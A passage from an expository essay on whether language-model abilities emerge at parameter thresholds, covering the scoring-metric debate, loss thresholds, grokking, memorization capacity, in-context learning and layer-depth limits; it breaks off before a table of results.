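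Wei and colleagues found clear evidence that the number of parameters needed for a task is not fixed. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion stayed near chance, but a version of PaLM with only 62 billion parameters and less training computation did better than chance. Nobody has tested every difference between the models because doing so would cost too much. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM's training text may have been better, with more computer code and more languages, and that splitting numbers into single digits may have helped.

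Something similar happened with following instructions. At first, extra training on tasks phrased as instructions seemed to help only models with at least 68 billion parameters, and it hurt models with 8 billion or fewer. Another group soon got the same behavior from a model with 11 billion parameters and a different design. OpenAI then used human feedback to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and human raters preferred its answers to those of much larger models. Wei and colleagues wrote that they were not claiming that any ability requires a specific scale.

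### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. Many tests give a point only if the whole answer is right. If the chance of getting each token right is independent of the others, the chance of getting them all right is

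accuracy ≈ (per-token accuracy)^(number of tokens)

For a 30-token answer, the table compares the chance of getting every token right with a less strict measure, the average number of wrong tokens.

| Per-token accuracy | Chance that all 30 tokens are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% | 6 |
| 0.90 | 4% | 3 |
| 0.95 | 21% | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 74% | 0.3 |

The models in the first two rows both appear to fail under the strict rule, although the second makes half as many mistakes as the first. From the second row to the last, the strict score rises by 70 percentage points, while per-token accuracy rises by only 9.

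Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to size through the scaling trend that Kaplan and colleagues found. If the loss on each token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, then per-token accuracy, which is e^(−loss), also changes smoothly, and so does its thirtieth power. If a hundredfold increase in size cut the per-token loss to a tenth, moving from the second row to the last would take roughly a hundredfold increase, which is not a narrow range. The change looks abrupt on the usual charts because they show size on a logarithmic scale and include only a few models.

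Small tests can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly at a certain size. A model that is right 0.1 percent of the time will most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions, so it seems to lack the ability altogether. Schaeffer and colleagues generated many more test questions for two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. All four GPT-3 models available to them, including one with 350 million parameters, then scored above chance. When they scored the same outputs by counting wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, performance improved smoothly with size.

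Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate a small improvement because a model gets the point only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. With two options, raising that probability from 49 to 51 percent turns a wrong answer into a right one. The Brier score changes gradually instead, because it measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer. When Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score on tasks where LaMDA had seemed to jump under multiple-choice grading, the jump disappeared.

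Schaeffer and colleagues also checked which scoring rules had produced the published claims about BIG-Bench. More than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two rules, multiple-choice grading and exact match of the whole answer, although BIG-Bench has 39 preferred rules and often scores the same task in several ways. By choosing strict enough scoring rules, they also made "emergent" abilities appear in networks that process images, where nobody had reported them before. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centered AI that bigger models do better but that there is no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts.

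Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer was already improving in small models whose scores were still flat. They doubted that the lack of partial credit was the full explanation, because scores also jump on tasks where the model only has to choose a category or an option. Schaeffer's point about multiple-choice grading is a reply to that objection.

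Strict scoring can be appropriate, since a sum with one incorrect digit is incorrect and a computer program with one faulty character may not run. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task, which the mathematical form of a metric can't decide. Someone who needs a correct 30-token answer will find the model in the second row of the table nearly useless and the one in the last row useful, even if no abrupt change inside the networks produced that difference.

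### Thresholds in training loss

Some jumps in ability seem to remain when the metric changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens of training and gave the copies 12 tests, so they could compare models of different sizes at the same training loss.

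On eight of the tests, including reading comprehension and general knowledge, performance improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, all three models scored no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. These four were two exams, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and two sets of math word problems. Models of different sizes did equally well at the same loss.

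The threshold remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy on the two exams with smoother measures. The probability that the models gave to the correct answer began to rise at about the same loss. The Brier score, for which lower is better, improved before that point but didn't fall below 0.75 until the loss passed the threshold. A model that knows nothing can improve its score to 0.75 on a four-option test by spreading its probability evenly, so the earlier improvement doesn't necessarily support Schaeffer.

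A threshold in loss explains why a threshold in size can appear and why it moves. For a fixed amount of training text, the loss of a network with N parameters roughly follows

loss = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the network was, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to the data. If an ability requires the loss to fall to some value η, the smallest sufficient network has

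N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

parameters. Better training can change this number a great deal. Suppose that η is 2.2, L∞ is 1.7 and α is one third. If more text lowered L∞ to 1.6, the required number of parameters would fall by 42 percent. The size at which an ability appears is therefore a by-product of the loss, the design and the training text. In the experiment itself, the model with 32 billion parameters went from chance to well above it during training without gaining a single parameter.

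Beyond the threshold, the scores climbed gradually, which is evidence of a definite starting point more than of a steep transition. The starting point could even be a sharp cutoff, but the test scores fluctuate and copies were saved 43 billion tokens apart, so the result can't be more exact than a loss of "about 2.2". The number also has no meaning outside this experiment, since loss depends on the text and on how a program splits it into tokens. Du and colleagues warn that further tipping points may not exist at larger scales.

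*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern in small transformers. The task was to recall a sequence from earlier in the context and continue it. Larger networks learned to do this after fewer training examples, but networks of most sizes learned it at about the same loss. On one measure, the smallest network improved at a slightly higher loss than the others.

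Reviewers still treat it as an open question whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that the suddenness of emergent abilities is contested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures and in networks' internal representations. It adds that nobody yet knows which changes in behavior reflect a real change in how a model works. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that progress can be smooth overall but abrupt on single tasks.

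### Networks of the same size can succeed or fail

All of these studies share a weakness in that researchers usually train only one network at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds. Networks of the same size differed only in random factors, such as the initial values of their parameters.

In one task, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers of different sizes, 200 at each size, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some networks adding the longer numbers well and others failing almost completely. The share of successful networks grew gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at the size where successful networks began to outnumber failing ones.

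A researcher who trained one network per size would usually see that jump and might take it for a threshold. On a similar task, in which networks had to count from one number to another, performance leapt suddenly with size in some series of runs and improved almost steadily in others, although the training data and settings were the same. In one range of sizes, making the networks wider lowered their average score because a smaller share of them succeeded.

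The networks still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, each network's loss on the worst token of its answer, so strict scoring did not create the groups. This suggests that better metrics don't always turn jumps into smooth curves. Some smaller networks also had the ability already, which suggests that an ability can become available below the size where a chart shows the jump.

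Highly successful adders first appeared at a depth of three layers in the networks of fixed width, and at a width of 128 in those of fixed depth. Below these thresholds, trying different starting values did not seem to help. In the fixed-width networks, going from two layers to three changed the result from failure at every attempt to success at some. Zhao and colleagues interpret the thresholds as the minimum capacity for the task.

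A grammar task shows more clearly how networks of equal size can differ in kind. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both of two possible rules. The correct rule in English moves the main auxiliary verb to the front of the sentence. The other moves the first auxiliary. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the other produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

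Zhao and colleagues trained 80 networks of each depth and tested them on sentences where the two rules give different results. Networks with three layers were right about 70 percent of the time, which suggests that they did not apply either rule consistently. Networks with six layers were more consistent, but which rule they learned depended on chance. Most were right every time, while some were always wrong because they had learned the other rule.

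To test real language models without the expense of training them from scratch, Zhao and colleagues took two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, erased part of the last layers and retrained each model 80 times. MMLU's practice questions made up 10 percent of the retraining text. The versions with 0.5 billion parameters split into a group that could answer in the multiple-choice format and a group that could not. Those with 1.5 billion all did about as well as chance or better. This is weaker evidence than the addition task, because the models had already learned most of what they knew and the ability tested was largely following a format. Nobody has trained hundreds of frontier models from scratch to see whether their abilities vary in the same way.

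These results require a change in the heap argument. Even for a precise task, a fixed design and fixed training text, some networks with a billion parameters may be able to do the task while others cannot. It is therefore better to state the share that can, such as 60 percent. Adding one parameter would change that share only slightly, as the tolerance premise suggests, yet each individual network might either clearly have the ability or clearly lack it.

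### A sudden change within one small network

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for abrupt changes in a model with only 3.6 million parameters. In physics, a phase transition is a change such as water turning to steam. They trained the model to write in the style of Shakespeare one character at a time, and sampled its output throughout 600 rounds of training, with five separate runs.

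At first the model produced fragments such as "th" and "yo". Later it produced real words, and the average length of its correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters along an S-shaped curve. Hong and Hong divided the output into 21-word stretches and counted the correct words in each. Early on, the counts varied roughly as they would if correct words came up at random, but they became more even after the transition. Several of their measures changed direction between rounds 230 and 250, while the training loss fell smoothly.

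This shows that a fairly sudden change in behavior does not require a large model. All five runs used the same size of network and the change happened over training time, so they can't show whether there is a threshold in size. The timing is also less sharp than the narrow band suggests, since the stock of correct words was still growing quickly until about round 400. The smooth average loss is consistent with the model gradually getting better at predicting the next character, and producing whole words once it got enough characters in a row right. Schaeffer's explanation could apply here too, even though word length is not a pass-or-fail score. Other researchers have found more dramatic changes during training, called grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has memorized its examples.

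### A general ability factor in 591 models

Even a real jump on one task would not be a jump in general intelligence. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, by Ilić and Gignac, comes closest to measuring how general ability varies with size. It uses a method from research on human intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use factor analysis to summarize what the scores have in common in a single number, the general factor. Ilić and Gignac applied factor analysis to 591 models, using scores they downloaded from the website Hugging Face in March 2024.

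One study gave language models 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialized knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. One general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation in scores, while in people it usually accounts for 40 to 50 percent. Part of the difference may come from the tests, which were all verbal or mathematical, a narrower range than a full human intelligence test covers.

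Ilić and Gignac plotted each model's general factor score against its number of parameters. The scores rose steeply from 100 million to about 10 billion parameters, leveled off between 10 and 20 billion, and rose slowly from 30 to 80 billion. There were too few models above 80 billion to continue the curve.

The curve's shape depends on the scale of the chart, so the steep part does not necessarily mark the size at which general ability arrives. Going from 100 million to 10 billion parameters takes between six and seven doublings, while going from 10 to 80 billion takes only three. If every doubling improved a model by the same amount, a chart with equal spacing per billion parameters would still show a steep rise followed by a much flatter one. The plateau between 10 and 20 billion does not fit that pattern, but it could come from differences between the models available at those sizes.

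The method could also have hidden a sudden jump. The curve is a moving average in which each point draws on three quarters of the models, so a jump between 7 and 8 billion parameters, for example, would look like a gradual rise. The study can show the broad trend and the diminishing returns, but not whether there is a sharp cutoff.

Size was also a fairly weak guide to ability. Its correlation with the general factor was 0.54, so a straight-line relationship with size explains about 29 percent of the variation in that factor. The rest must come from other things, such as training data, design and later fine-tuning. Some of these could also account for part of the correlation, because the models came from many developers, and a company that can afford a larger network can often afford better data.

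Ilić and Gignac preferred to call the factor "artificial general ability" rather than "artificial general intelligence", partly because the tests left out spatial reasoning and partly because the scores might reflect learned expertise more than an ability to deal with new problems. They also pointed out that psychologists find a general factor among people at all levels of ability. General intelligence in this sense does not begin at a certain score, because weak and strong models are both on the scale.

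### The size needed for a given score can fall

The figure of 10 billion parameters describes the models on one website in March 2024. Better training had already changed what a network of a given size could do, so the figure was never a constant. Du and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA-13B, which has 13 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as GPT-3, but beat it on MMLU. They attribute this to more and better-filtered training text.

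Wei and colleagues list a similar case. Models in DeepMind's Gopher family needed 280 billion parameters to do better than chance on 26 of MMLU's subjects. Chinchilla, another DeepMind model, did so on 30 subjects with 70 billion parameters and about the same training computation. A smaller network can process more training text with the same computation.

If someone repeated the study of 591 models with better-trained models, the curve would probably be higher at every size, and a score that took 10 billion parameters in 2024 would take fewer. A parameter threshold for general intelligence would also fall as training improved, even if it were exact at any given time.

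### Emergent capability and emergent intelligence

The dispute so far has taken "emergent" to mean sudden or unexpected. Krakauer and colleagues think that this misses what makes emergence important. In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent when a system organizes itself so that a much simpler description is enough to predict what it does. For example, engineers can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and total mass, without following any of its molecules. The change that makes such a description possible may be abrupt, but it doesn't have to be.

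An ability can appear suddenly without being emergent. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a computer program that works only when its last part is in place. Adding that part takes the program from complete failure to complete success, but the programmer put every part there, and no new and simpler level of organization has appeared. Similarly, a language model might seem to gain an ability suddenly because training has supplied the last of many separate parts.

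Critics also question the comparison with phase transitions in physics. Water boils as a single quantity, its temperature, rises. The "size" on a chart of language models is a count of billions of parameters, each set by training, and larger models are often also trained on more text full of human knowledge. To show that a larger network has entered a new phase, researchers would have to find a reorganization inside it, which they can't do from a curve of test scores.

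A possible example is a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had developed an internal representation of the board, which it had never been shown. Such a representation would be a compact model of the game rather than a long list of move sequences. But a later study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the network relies on it to choose moves. The experiment also did not vary the network's size, so even a clear positive result would not locate a threshold.

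Krakauer and colleagues distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A system has an emergent capability if an internal reorganization lets it do a particular thing well. Emergent intelligence means using compact internal concepts to solve a broad range of problems, often by analogy. Physicists, for instance, apply the inverse square law to gravity, electricity and sound. Krakauer and colleagues propose the phrase "less is more" for intelligence, in contrast to Anderson's phrase for emergence, "more is different". A calculator has many capabilities and far exceeds people at arithmetic, but it can't adapt one of its procedures to a new kind of problem.

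In September 2025, they judged that language models had shown emergent capability at best, not emergent intelligence. They cited the models' enormous number of parameters, their high energy use and the complicated mechanisms researchers had found behind even simple answers. Higher test scores since then would not by themselves change this judgment, because it concerns how a model reaches its answers.

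People who define general intelligence by the range of problems a system can solve, as Legg and Hutter do, will not accept that efficiency is part of it. The evidence about internal mechanisms is also incomplete. A full account of the nerve cells behind a simple human remark would be complicated too, yet people predict one another well by talking about beliefs and desires. Krakauer and colleagues use this example to show that human thought has a compact description. Researchers can investigate whether large language models also have one.

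Under the "less is more" standard, intelligence means solving more problems with fewer resources, so a small network that matches a large one is the better candidate for general intelligence. A fall in the size needed for a given score would then matter more than the size at which that score first appeared, provided the smaller models had learned more general concepts and not just stored separate skills more compactly.

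## When a network stops memorizing and starts generalizing

A network that has memorized a set of sums and one that has learned to add will give the same answers to those sums. Researchers can tell the two apart by testing them on new sums, and for some small networks they have also worked out the method the network uses. Millière and Buckner use one of these networks as a case study. Such networks are the best place to look for a point where a network switches from stored patterns to a general method.

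### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. In arithmetic modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, so 90 + 10 is 3. Dividing 1 by 2 gives 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps around to 1. The researchers gave the network each number as an unrelated symbol, so it had to learn even the order of the numbers from examples. They trained it on half of the possible divisions and tested it on the other half.

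The network answered almost all the training questions correctly within 1,000 training steps. It showed very little generalization to the held-out half until step 100,000, and took nearly a million steps to get almost all of those questions right. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalization grokking. The network had about 400,000 parameters throughout, so it went from memorizing to generalizing without growing.

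The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. On a related task, when the training set contained 25 to 30 percent of the possible examples, removing one percentage point lengthened the typical time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent. With plenty of examples, accuracy on new questions rose along with accuracy on the training questions. On a more complicated formula, the network did not generalize in the time allowed, even with 95 percent of the examples.

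### From stored sums to rotations

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. They trained a transformer with a single layer to add modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. After training, the network added two numbers, a and b, by turning them into angles:

1. It represents a and b as positions on a circle, using the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb. Here w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, so counting from 0 to 113 goes around the circle exactly k times.
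2. It adds the angles with the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching identity for sines.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

The network does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results. Using several values helps because a single slow wave hardly separates neighboring answers. With k = 1, the correct answer would score 1 and the next number 0.998. With the network's five values weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the next number about −2.

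Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by deleting parts of the network's output. Without the five frequencies, performance fell to chance. When they kept those frequencies and deleted everything else, the loss fell by 70 percent. They then applied similar deletions to copies of the network saved during training, to measure how much it relied on each method at each stage:

| Training rounds | Accuracy on new sums | Change inside the network |
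|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Low | It memorizes the training sums and makes no use of the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Still low | The rotation method steadily gets stronger |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Jumps to nearly 100% | The memorized answers fade away |

The jump therefore came after the network had learned the general method. Before the jump, the memorized part still contributed to every output, and it could only interfere with new sums. Nanda and colleagues attribute its removal to weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking every parameter. The rotation method needs smaller parameter values than a store of separate answers, so it survives the shrinking better. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar pressure, although the example with the longest delay in the original experiments used none.

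Recalling sums and calculating them are different in kind, but the network moved from one to the other gradually. For 8,000 rounds it did some of each. Test accuracy alone would have made the change look sudden and later than it was.

The evidence that the addition network changed its mechanism comes from the analysis of its parts. Late generalization, or grokking, is weaker evidence on its own. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it even in linear regression, where the model computes a weighted sum of its inputs both before and after it generalizes.

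### How much a parameter can store

A network can memorize only a limited amount of information. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured this limit by training transformers on strings of random tokens. Random strings have no general rule to learn, so a model can predict one better than chance only if it has stored information about that string.

Each token was one of 2,048 possibilities, which takes 11 bits to specify, so a string of 64 tokens contained 704 bits. If a trained model gives the correct next token a probability of one half, someone who has the model needs only 1 more bit to identify that token, so the model has stored the other 10. Morris and colleagues added up the stored bits over whole training sets. The models memorized small sets completely, but as the sets grew, the total leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, in models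 with 100,000 to 20 million parameters.

At that rate, a model with one billion parameters could store 3.6 billion bits, or about 450 megabytes, enough for roughly 5 million of the random strings. This estimate assumes that the rate holds for a model 50 times larger than any in the random-string experiment. The parameters themselves would take up 2 gigabytes as 16-bit numbers. Doubling parameter precision to 32 bits raised the measured capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

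The rate also varies between experiments. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, which came from made-up facts instead of random strings. Small transformers in another experiment, described below, stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter. By any of these estimates, each added parameter stores less than the 8 bits that a single letter takes up in an ordinary text file.

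Morris and colleagues then trained models on real text, where general patterns do help. As the training set approached a model's capacity, the model got worse at predicting new text. Once the training set exceeded that capacity, the model's predictions improved rapidly. This decline and recovery is known as double descent. One explanation is that a model with no room to store each passage separately has to store what the passages have in common.

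The models still reproduced some training passages, but this wasn't necessarily memorization. With large enough training sets, they completed passages from the training text no more often than passages they had never seen. This result depends on removing duplicates from the training text.

Current language models are far past this threshold. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits. If its loss were 2, each token would carry about 2.9 bits, and the text would contain about 1,500 times as much information as the model could store. Even a network with as many parameters as Kimi K3 would be over capacity with that much text. Running out of storage therefore can't explain the difference between small and large language models, since both run out, and a smaller model trained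 on the same text runs out sooner.

### Larger networks can memorize first

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained transformers of many sizes on modular division, with ten random starts for each size. The smallest learned neither the training examples nor the rule. Somewhat larger ones generalized immediately, without memorizing first. Only the larger networks consistently grokked, meaning that they memorized first and generalized later.

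A shortage of storage doesn't explain this. For arithmetic modulo 113, the training answers contain about 43,000 bits. Storing them would take about 55,000 parameters at the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured. Some networks with estimated capacities well above the size of their training set still generalized without delay.

Song and Ye explain the result as a race between memorizing and generalizing. They measured how long networks took to memorize by training them on random answers, then compared that with how long the same networks took to learn division. Both times fell as networks grew, but memorization sped up more. Networks began to grok consistently near the size at which memorizing became faster than learning division. Across ten versions of the task, the sizes predicted from this crossover fell in almost the same order as the actual ones, although grokking typically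 began at a size about 32 percent smaller than predicted.

Their formulas also predicted that beyond a modulus of about 168, no network of any size would grok consistently. This was roughly right, with some exceptions at 173, 181 and 191 but none at 193, 197 or 199. So for some training sets, there is no size at which consistent grokking begins.

Larger networks learned the rule sooner in the experiment, although they memorized the answers even sooner. By the fitted formula, doubling the number of parameters cut the time needed to generalize by about half. The experiment therefore doesn't show that larger networks are worse at generalizing.

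### Learning a list of tasks or a rule for any task

The number of different tasks in the training data can matter as much as the number of examples. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, using a problem like estimating house prices. Suppose each house has eight measured features, and its price is a weighted sum of them plus random noise. A task is one set of eight weights. The prompt gives up to 16 houses with their prices, and the transformer has to predict each price from the examples before it.

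A network could succeed either by storing every set of weights from training and working out which ones best fit the prompt, or by estimating the weights directly from the prompt with ridge regression, a standard statistical method. Storing the weights works better on the training tasks, but only ridge regression works well on new ones. The best possible predictions under each method are known exactly, so Raventós and colleagues could check which method a network's outputs matched.

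With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved as if it had stored a list of them. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions moved smoothly toward those of ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues placed the threshold at the number of tasks where the effect of extra training data reversed. More examples of the same tasks made the network rely more on the list below that threshold but made it more general above it, even though the list would have given a lower training loss.

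The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for a network with 8 layers and a width of 128, and between 2,048 and 4,096 for one with 4 layers and a width of 64. By the usual formula, the larger network had eight times as many parameters, and its threshold was about eight times as high. Making the small network wider or deeper raised its threshold, but widening the larger one had no effect. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also made performance somewhat worse.

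The change became steeper with more training data, and Raventós and colleagues infer that it would be perfectly sharp with infinitely many examples per task. Real experiments have finitely many examples, so there is no exact cutoff, and adding one more task would make almost no difference.

### What moves the threshold or reverses the change

Generalization can also come first and then disappear. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found this in three settings, including the regression problem. Networks trained on an intermediate number of tasks first behaved as if they had learned the general rule, then came to rely on the stored tasks as training continued. A weighted average of the two methods predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly. The weights shifted toward the stored tasks during training because, although the general rule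 is simpler, a list of the training tasks eventually predicts the training data better.

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) gives a small mathematical example of how task diversity affects whether a network memorizes or generalizes. The loss on new data rose during training with 10 training tasks but fell steadily with 100.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined what changed inside the networks. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from different sources, each a fixed table of probabilities for which of ten symbols follows which. One mechanism the networks learned, an induction head, finds earlier appearances of the current symbol and averages what came next, which works for any source. Another condenses the whole sequence into a summary that identifies the source, then retrieves that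 source's stored table. When Gibson and colleagues replaced a sequence's summary with one from a different sequence, the network predicted using the table for that different sequence's source.

The threshold for learning the general mechanism was about 94 sources. Of 64 networks trained with that many sources and differing only in their random starting values, most either developed the general mechanism early or never did. Slowing the learning of the general mechanism roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorization raised it about tenfold. These results fit Song and Ye's idea of a race between the two.

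Between 94 and about 7,000 sources, networks learned the general mechanism but later stopped using it. Gibson and colleagues estimate that above 7,000 the mechanism would last indefinitely, because the network could no longer encode and retrieve so many tables. That limit depends on the network's size. In a simplified version of the network, removing one layer from the part that retrieves the tables cut the limit by a factor of ten, so a smaller network would keep generalizing with fewer sources than a larger one would need.

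Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derived similar timing mathematically for a simpler task, in which each topic is a fixed set of word probabilities. The amount of data needed to learn the general rule does not depend on the number of topics. A network specializes in the training topics only once it has been trained on more tokens than there are word probabilities across all the topics, or about 16,000 tokens for 512 topics and a 32-word vocabulary. They conclude that, as data from the same topics accumulate, specialization is inevitable unless something limits the network's parameters or its training.

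This can be reconciled with the finding that models generalize when their training data exceed their capacity, because the effect of more data depends on how much of it is new. New text gives a model more to store, whereas more samples from the same 512 topics only make those topics easier to learn.

The effect of adding parameters depends on which part of the network they are added to. In *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to label images either from examples in the prompt or from memory. Going from 4 layers to 12 made the networks better at using the prompt and slightly worse at recalling labels from training. Enlarging the part that encodes each image improved recall but nearly eliminated the networks' ability to learn from the prompt.

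Parameter count alone therefore doesn't determine which side of these thresholds a network is on. A model with a billion parameters might memorize a small training set and generalize from a large one. The same model might also memorize early in training and generalize later, or the reverse. In the storage experiments, the important quantity was the ratio of data to capacity, so doubling both would leave a model equally far from the threshold.

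### The case for a real change of mechanism

Someone who believes in a difference in kind could accept all of this. They only need to show that the mechanism changes, and in the addition network it clearly did. The network went from storing answers to some sums to having a procedure that worked for all of them. Gibson and colleagues' networks are equally good evidence, because replacing one internal summary changed the predictions as their account of the mechanism implied. The change is no less real because its thresholds move, just as water still boils even though its boiling point depends on air pressure.

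These results also suggest that training on prediction can produce more than a store of examples. The addition network was trained only to give the right answers to about 3,800 sums, but it learned a method that correctly solved nearly 9,000 others.

However, memorizing and generalizing are not always clearly distinct. Cagnetta and Christensen think "memorizing" is a misleading name for specialization, because the specialized network stores the topics, not the training documents, and can handle new documents on those topics. Gibson and colleagues found that the kind of mechanism that retrieves stored tables can also generalize to new sources if it has enough capacity and sufficiently varied training. Even the rotation method is pattern recognition in the broad sense, although it doesn't look up stored answers.

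The general methods are also very narrow. The addition network handles 113 symbols and one operation, and could not add modulo 97 without further training. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a network trained on modular multiplication learns a related but different method, which uses logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can lead networks to add in qualitatively different ways.

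Nanda and colleagues note that larger models use many more mechanisms to solve much harder problems, and that their own analysis took a lot of manual work. If a language model learned thousands of these mechanisms at different points in training, its overall ability could rise smoothly even though learning each one was a qualitative change.

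## What each added layer makes possible

Most reported thresholds in network size come from experiments, so they are only as exact as the measurements. Researchers have also proved some exact thresholds for depth, where transformers with a certain number of layers can do a task that transformers with one layer fewer can't. The simplest example of what an extra layer adds is a kind of copying that normally takes two layers.

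### Copying in two steps

The attention part of a layer has several attention heads, which work side by side and collect different information from earlier tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before. Gibson and colleagues later found the same mechanism in their small networks.

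For example, the name "Dursleys" appears several times at the start of the first Harry Potter book, and the token "leys" follows the token "urs" each time. A transformer can use this in two steps:

1. A head in one layer adds information about each token to the list of numbers for the token after it. The list for "leys" then contains a record that "urs" came just before.
2. When "urs" appears again, a head in a later layer searches the earlier tokens for one with that record. It finds "leys" and raises the probability that "leys" comes next.

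One layer is not enough because all the heads in a layer work at the same time, using numbers from the layer before. In the first layer, the list of numbers for "leys" holds no record of the token before it, so a search for whatever followed "urs" has nothing to match. The method works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so it isn't a stored list of common pairs.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models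 never formed induction heads and never developed much in-context learning.

The change made the models better at predicting repeated text but worse at predicting text that broke a pattern. For instance, after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", they became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter".

Adding a second layer therefore made a large difference, but by this measure further layers added little, since models of very different sizes had about the same score. The measure may understate some progress because, as Olsson and colleagues point out, cutting the loss by a fixed amount is probably harder when the loss is already low.

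Whether a second layer is needed also depends on the design. Olsson and colleagues built transformers in which each head could mix the numbers it uses to recognize a token with those for the previous token, with one extra parameter per head controlling the mixture. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning too. The extra parameter makes this difference only because of the new connection it controls. Adding a parameter to an ordinary one-layer network would not have the same effect.

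The evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning is strong for small models. When Olsson and colleagues removed these heads from small transformers that had no feedforward layers, almost all of the in-context learning disappeared. For large models they had only correlations, sometimes based on 15 snapshots taken during training.

### One more layer for one more block

Yang and colleagues proved exactly how the number of layers in a transformer limits its ability to recognize strings with a given number of blocks. The strings alternate between blocks of a's and blocks of b's, starting with a, so "aaabba" has three blocks. The transformer must correctly accept or reject every string, however long. With k layers, it can do this for k blocks but not for k + 1.

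In their experiments, Yang and colleagues used an easier version in which the network reads a valid string and must decide, after each letter, whether the string could end there. It doesn't have to reject invalid strings, which saves two layers, so a transformer with k layers can handle k + 2 blocks but not k + 3.

Comparing one layer with two shows where the limit comes from. A single layer can count letters, so it can detect that a valid string has reached its third block by checking that the current letter is an a and that at least one b has appeared. Detecting the fourth block means checking that the current letter is a b and that some earlier a has a b before it. This requires one count inside another, which the second layer makes possible.

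Yang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of 201 to 250 letters and tested them on strings of up to 400. They counted an answer as correct only if the network was right at every position. Some of the results, in percent:

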